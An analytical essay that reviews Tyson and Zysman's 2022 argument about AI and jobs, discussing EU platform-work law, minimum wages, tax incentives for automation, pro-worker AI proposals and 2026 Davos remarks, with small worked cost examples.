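The European Union has mainly chosen to treat more platform workers as employees. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, if the facts show that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Next Web's *EU employment law 2026 moved the burden of proof to you* (2026) explains that the presumption continues to apply while a platform contests it. The definition of a platform is broad enough to include freelance marketplaces.

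The directive also covers platforms' use of algorithms to rate and dismiss workers, which the essay hardly discusses. Tyson and Zysman describe algorithms mainly as a way of matching workers with tasks. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. Under the directive, platforms must tell workers how automated systems are used to evaluate them, and only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

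EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write these rules into national law. Haász (2026) reported two days later, in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so in time. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

Institutions that protect factory workers don't automatically extend to couriers. Germany, the essay's example of good institutions, was among eight countries that had not even published a draft law by December 1, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Its coalition was divided, so it had also been the only country to abstain when EU governments adopted the directive, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026).

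Even full compliance would leave many platform workers self-employed. The presumption is meant for workers wrongly classified as independent contractors, who make up one in five platform workers according to a European Commission estimate cited by Simet and Bacciarelli. Workers who really are self-employed would still need something like portable benefits.

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty that comes closer to covering them, Convention No. 193 on platform work. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) describes it as covering both employees and the self-employed, with standards on pay, safety and social security. It binds only countries that ratify it, and they have considerable freedom in how they apply it.

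### Income support for low earners

Some jobs will stay badly paid even if workers have training and legal protection. Tyson and Zysman cite routine work in hospitality, health care and childcare, much of it done by women and people with little education. They want minimum wages, tax credits for people in work and basic income supplements to raise these workers' after-tax earnings to a level they can live on.

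Employers pay for a higher minimum wage, at least at first, while taxpayers pay for tax credits and income supplements. These policies can address the low pay of a bad job, but they don't give a cleaner a career path or improve the job in other ways.

Raising the minimum wage would also do little for people whom the law treats as self-employed unless their legal status changed. In a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux that Simet and Bacciarelli cite, respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

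Higher minimum wages and employer-funded benefits also make labor more expensive. Tyson wrote in 2019 that high labor costs encourage firms to automate, but she and Zysman don't consider in the essay whether their proposals would encourage automation.

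## Why firms automate, and how the essay was received

Most of the policies Tyson and Zysman propose help workers after a firm has automated, but the end of their essay discusses the decision to automate. They argue that science determines which tasks machines could do, but that in a market economy firms decide which of those tasks to automate. A hospital that could automate its record-keeping may keep its clerks because the software costs too much, or because nobody has worked out how to reorganize the wards around it.

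Tyson and Zysman think several things push firms toward replacing people. Governments tax labor more heavily than machinery and software, and they subsidize research into labor-saving technology. In the United States especially, companies make decisions in their shareholders' interests and give workers little say. AI's developers and buyers also care more about whether it outperforms humans than whether it creates good jobs. The essay covers this in about a page, without figures.

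Research subsidies favor automation only if researchers already lean that way, so this point depends on the last one. A tax credit for research can pay for a tool that helps nurses as easily as for one that replaces clerks.

### How a tax difference can make a machine pay

Suppose a worker and a machine produce exactly the same output. The worker earns $50,000 a year, and the machine costs $52,000 a year to own and run. Without taxes, the firm would keep the worker. Now suppose the government adds 15 percent to the cost of labor and 5 percent to the cost of machines (all these figures are invented):

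| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost before tax | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Tax | $7,500 | $2,600 |
| Cost to the firm | $57,500 | $54,600 |
| Cost to the firm if both rates were 10% | $55,000 | $57,200 |

The firm saves $2,900 a year by buying the machine, even though the machine produces no more than the worker and uses $2,000 more in resources. The government loses $4,900 in revenue, which equals the firm's saving plus the wasted resources. If the worker can't find another job that pays as well, the total loss is larger.

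Equal rates would save this job, but with these numbers the tax gap changes the firm's decision only if the machine costs between $50,000 and about $54,800. The firm would buy a $30,000 machine under either system, so if AI keeps getting cheaper, equal taxes will protect fewer and fewer jobs. The gap also matters less if employers pass the tax on to workers through lower wages.

### Who makes the decision

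Zysman and Nitzberg (2024), in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, cite a study of the United States and Denmark by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues. The study found that wages fell within five years of a firm appointing a manager with a business education.

They also cite research by Susan Helper and colleagues on how firms use robots. Some managers assume that the people closest to production know things nobody else knows, and these managers tend to use robots to complement shop-floor workers. Others see labor and machines as substitutes and tend to use robots to replace workers. The managers' outlook seemed to affect how a firm used robots, but not whether it adopted automation.

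That supports the essay's claim that technology alone doesn't determine the outcome. But owners choose their managers, so a firm that already plans to cut wages may appoint someone who will do it.

### Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap"

In *The Turing Trap*, an essay from the same issue of *Dædalus*, Brynjolfsson (2022) explains in more detail why automation is so attractive. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can imitate a person well enough to pass for one. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know in advance that the task is possible and useful. Managers like automation because labor is almost every company's largest cost, and because they can swap a machine into an existing task without redesigning the business.

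Brynjolfsson thinks this aims too low. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their time, such as herding sheep and weaving tunics, the Greeks would have had a lot of leisure but nothing like modern health or living standards. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, which also required new kinds of work.

He illustrates the tax problem with two firms that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first firm and its workers owe tax on wages. He adds that in 2021 the top federal tax rate was 37 percent on labor income and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. But those are personal tax rates, so they don't measure what a firm pays to hire a person instead of buying a machine.

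The trap is that workers lose bargaining power if AI makes them easy to replace. A government could still tax the owners of the machines and share out the money, but the recipients would have little power to resist if the owners later wanted to stop paying. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade, where the winners mostly didn't compensate the losers, although economists had expected them to.

This is a serious problem for Tyson and Zysman because the income supplements and tax credits they propose depend on lasting political support. It also makes the firm's original decision more important than they acknowledge. They write that well-designed policies could change firms' incentives, but don't say which policies.

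### Proposals for pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Two of their hypothetical tools could keep planes flying. One guides an untrained person with a screwdriver through the maintenance of an aircraft, which makes a mechanic's training less valuable. The other recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, which makes that training more valuable.

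Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a motive for automation unrelated to tax. Workers whose knowledge is central to a profitable product often earn more than they could elsewhere, and a firm can keep that extra money if it makes them replaceable. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 but could earn only $42,000 in another job. If a machine does the same work for $46,000, the firm gains $4,000 and the worker loses $8,000. The economy is $4,000 worse off, and taxing labor and capital equally wouldn't prevent this loss.

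They suggest nine directions for policy, including equalizing taxes on hiring and equipment, stricter antitrust enforcement, more say for workers, and legal protection for people whose expertise AI companies use as training data. Government purchasing may be the most practical place to start. Public insurance programs pay for 43 percent of American health care, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending, so the government could ask for tools that support nurses and teachers.

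The case that the market neglects such tools is still thin. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment.

Another objection to steering technology is that officials would have to know in advance which tools will help workers. Brynjolfsson doubts that any official could, since most technologies both help and replace people. One of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples shows the difficulty. A Chinese delivery platform built a chatbot to handle phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments. The chatbot does a task that other couriers do themselves, which sounds like automation, but it made these couriers better at their jobs.

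Adam Thierer titled his part of *Navigating the Future of Work* (Brynjolfsson, Thierer and Acemoglu, 2024) "We Can't Predict the Future of Work". If that is right, officials can't reliably pick the technologies that will create new jobs either.

I think this objection is strong when applied to subsidies for particular tools but weak when applied to equal taxes, which leave the choice to firms. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that public funding can interfere with competition, and suggest prizes that many teams compete for. They aren't sure American politics would tolerate the many publicly funded failures this would produce.

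### Few published responses

The 2022 essay seems to have attracted little debate. Apart from Zysman's own later work, publications that dispute its argument or build on it are hard to find. The summary service getAbstract gave Tyson and Zysman's essay 8 out of 10 and labeled it "controversial", but that is an editor's recommendation to busy readers and weak evidence of the essay's influence on research. A heading in the summary also refers to "more jobs, but fewer good jobs", which is a stronger claim than the essay's forecast of enough jobs but not enough good ones.

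In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) thanks Tyson and other members of an expert panel on automation for influencing his thinking. This acknowledgment shows she was part of the discussion, but it isn't a response to the essay.

Timing may partly explain the essay's reception, since ChatGPT soon changed what people wanted to know about AI and work. The essay also summarizes other people's research, so scholars who need the evidence are likely to cite the original studies.

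Some critics reject the assumption, which the essay shares with most economics, that technology should complement work. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, contrasts mainstream economists, who see work as meaningful, with "post-work" writers, who consider work under capitalism meaningless and want full automation. Tyson and Zysman value good jobs mainly because most people depend on them for income and because political stability depends on them. A post-work writer could reply that a government can provide income without jobs. Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power is a better answer to that than anything in the essay.

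### Zysman's doubts about counting tasks

Zysman himself gave the fullest response, in his 2024 paper with Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They had Anthropic's model Claude write the first draft, then revised and rewrote it. Zysman and Nitzberg kept the description of AI as routine-biased technological change "on steroids". But they expected generative AI to most affect nonroutine mental tasks, so the term "routine-biased" fits it poorly.

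They also called the usual focus on tasks "misplaced", for four reasons:

- Tasks are the result of a firm's choices about what to sell, where to sell it and how to produce it. An analysis that starts with tasks can't explain those choices.
- Studies of tasks show what AI might affect, but leave out what it costs to introduce and whether it would pay.
- Firms combine tasks into jobs in different ways, and automating some of them may make a job better or a worker more productive.
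- Jobs change over time. Nobody was a YouTube creator thirty years ago, so a list of today's tasks is a poor guide to future work.

The second and third objections barely weaken the 2022 essay. Tyson and Zysman had already distinguished between what firms can automate and what they will automate, and they gave the example of nurses freed from paperwork.

The fourth matters more over a lifetime than over the ten years the essay covers. Brynjolfsson reports that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. If that change was steady over about eighty years, roughly 11 percent of workers would have moved into new occupations each decade. AI could speed this up, but most people would probably still be in familiar occupations in 2032.

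The first objection is the most damaging. The essay's forecasts for retail and manufacturing are mostly based on which existing tasks a machine could do. Its reinstatement effect allows for new tasks but gives no way to predict them. Zysman and Nitzberg describe how shopping moved from "brick and mortar" to "warehouses and wheels", a change in business strategy that a list of a shop assistant's tasks would not have revealed.

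### Starting from firms

Zysman and Nitzberg would begin with the industries most exposed to generative AI, then ask how firms there might use it to gain an advantage, who makes the decisions, and what that means for work. Their examples include law, financial advice, consulting, materials and pharmaceuticals. If AI makes a legal brief cheaper to draft, a law firm could employ fewer people, or sell more legal work and employ more.

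Tyson and Zysman support this approach with history. When Japanese manufacturers adopted computer-controlled machine tools, they grouped simple machines into flexible cells that relied on workers' knowledge. American firms often used similar technology to replace workers one for one. Studying tasks alone would not have revealed this difference.

Zysman and Nitzberg don't apply their method to an actual industry, and it produces no forecast that anyone could check. Counting tasks at least gives an answer, though that answer can be misleading. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since a firm choosing a strategy still has to know what the machines can do.

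Tyson and Zysman therefore propose a nonprofit consultancy to help firms find profitable ways to use AI that also make workers more capable. Government, business and worker organizations would fund it and take part in it. It could start by working for a few willing firms and charge them only if the advice proved useful. Officials wouldn't have to know in advance which technologies are good for workers, as they would if they subsidized particular tools. But the consultancy would do nothing about a firm that understands the alternatives and still earns more by replacing people.

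### Labor shortages

Zysman and Nitzberg also suggest that over the next few years rich countries may worry less about lost jobs and more about shortages of skilled workers. Tyson and Zysman had already predicted shortages in their 2022 essay, and expected them to speed up automation. If there are too few nurses, a robot that does some of their work may not put anyone out of a job.

By early 2026, labor market conditions differed between Europe and the United States. At a World Economic Forum session in Davos on January 21, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026), European Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis described historically low unemployment and a shrinking labor supply in the European Union. Jonas Prising, who runs the staffing company ManpowerGroup, said that the American labor market had weakened throughout 2025. A country can also have both problems at once,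 because a graduate who can't get a first job as a programmer can't fill a vacancy for an experienced nurse.

### Have AI's limits kept people in the loop?

Zysman and Nitzberg's optimism depends on the premise that AI's limits will keep people "in the loop". They argued that language models predict text without any model of how the world works, make things up, and can't explain their answers. People would therefore have to train the systems, select their data and judge their output. The two also thought most specialized work would almost always need an expert to check it.

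The technical part of this is dated now that AI agents do so much nonroutine work. At Davos, Ravi Kumar, the chief executive of the technology company Cognizant, described delegating whole pieces of work to agents with little direction. In his account, people still define the problem and check the result, but they are no longer involved at every stage.

Acemoglu and colleagues made a similar argument as recently as February 2026. They wrote that automation has to be almost flawless, while a tool that assists an expert can be useful even if it often makes mistakes. But a firm only needs a machine whose mistakes cost less than the wages it saves.

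Suppose a person handles an insurance claim for $15 and gets 1 percent of claims wrong, while an AI system handles it for $1 and gets 2 percent wrong. If each mistake costs $500, the average cost per claim, including mistakes, is $20 with the person and $11 with the AI, so the firm automates. If each mistake costs $5,000, the averages are $65 and $101, so the firm keeps the person.

This suggests that people will keep doing the work longest where mistakes are expensive, even if AI is good at it. A 2026 study of how far AI can replace occupations makes the same point in its title, *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*. Zysman and Nitzberg gave an early example, an Air Canada chatbot that promised refunds outside the airline's rules. A company may have to honor what its software promises.

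Zysman and Nitzberg also wrote that people and AI together do better than either alone in fields such as chess and radiology. Acemoglu and colleagues report more mixed evidence, with some combinations doing worse than the person or the AI alone. In those cases, a firm has less reason to keep a person involved.

Even where the premise holds, it doesn't protect many jobs by itself. If one lawyer checks briefs that ten lawyers used to write, a person is still in the loop, but nine people need other work unless the firm sells far more briefs.

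### Tyson at Davos

Tyson spoke at the same Davos session, which Brynjolfsson moderated, and her views had changed little since 2022. She said there was no evidence so far of long-term technological unemployment, and that governments should keep demand strong and help people through the transition. She was more worried about who would benefit. "The productivity surplus is going to capital," she said of the digital revolution of recent decades. She warned that AI could have the same effect, but did not claim that it already had.

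She also asked why a company would use AI to augment its workers if it could replace them. She believed a company's incentive was to automate if labor made up a large part of its costs and much of the work was fairly low-skill and easy to automate. Digital Watch's summary of the session leaves out the condition about low-skill work, which makes her claim sound much broader.

The larger a company's wage bill, the more it can save by automating. Cutting labor costs by 10 percent lowers total costs by 7 percent at a company where labor makes up 70 percent of them, but by only 2 percent where labor makes up 20 percent. This incentive would exist even if governments taxed workers and machines equally.

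Tyson asked what could encourage more companies to augment their workers. Kumar had said that his company, Cognizant, hired more graduates in the previous year than ever before. He had also said that AI raised productivity by 36 percent among the less productive half of the workers the company studied, and by 17 percent among the rest. Later in the session he said that companies focus on cutting costs because they can't find growth. If he is right, the strong demand Tyson wanted for the sake of employment would also give companies more reason to use AI to expand. But Cognizant sells technology services, and a hospital or an insurer with a steady number of customers may have fewer ways to grow.
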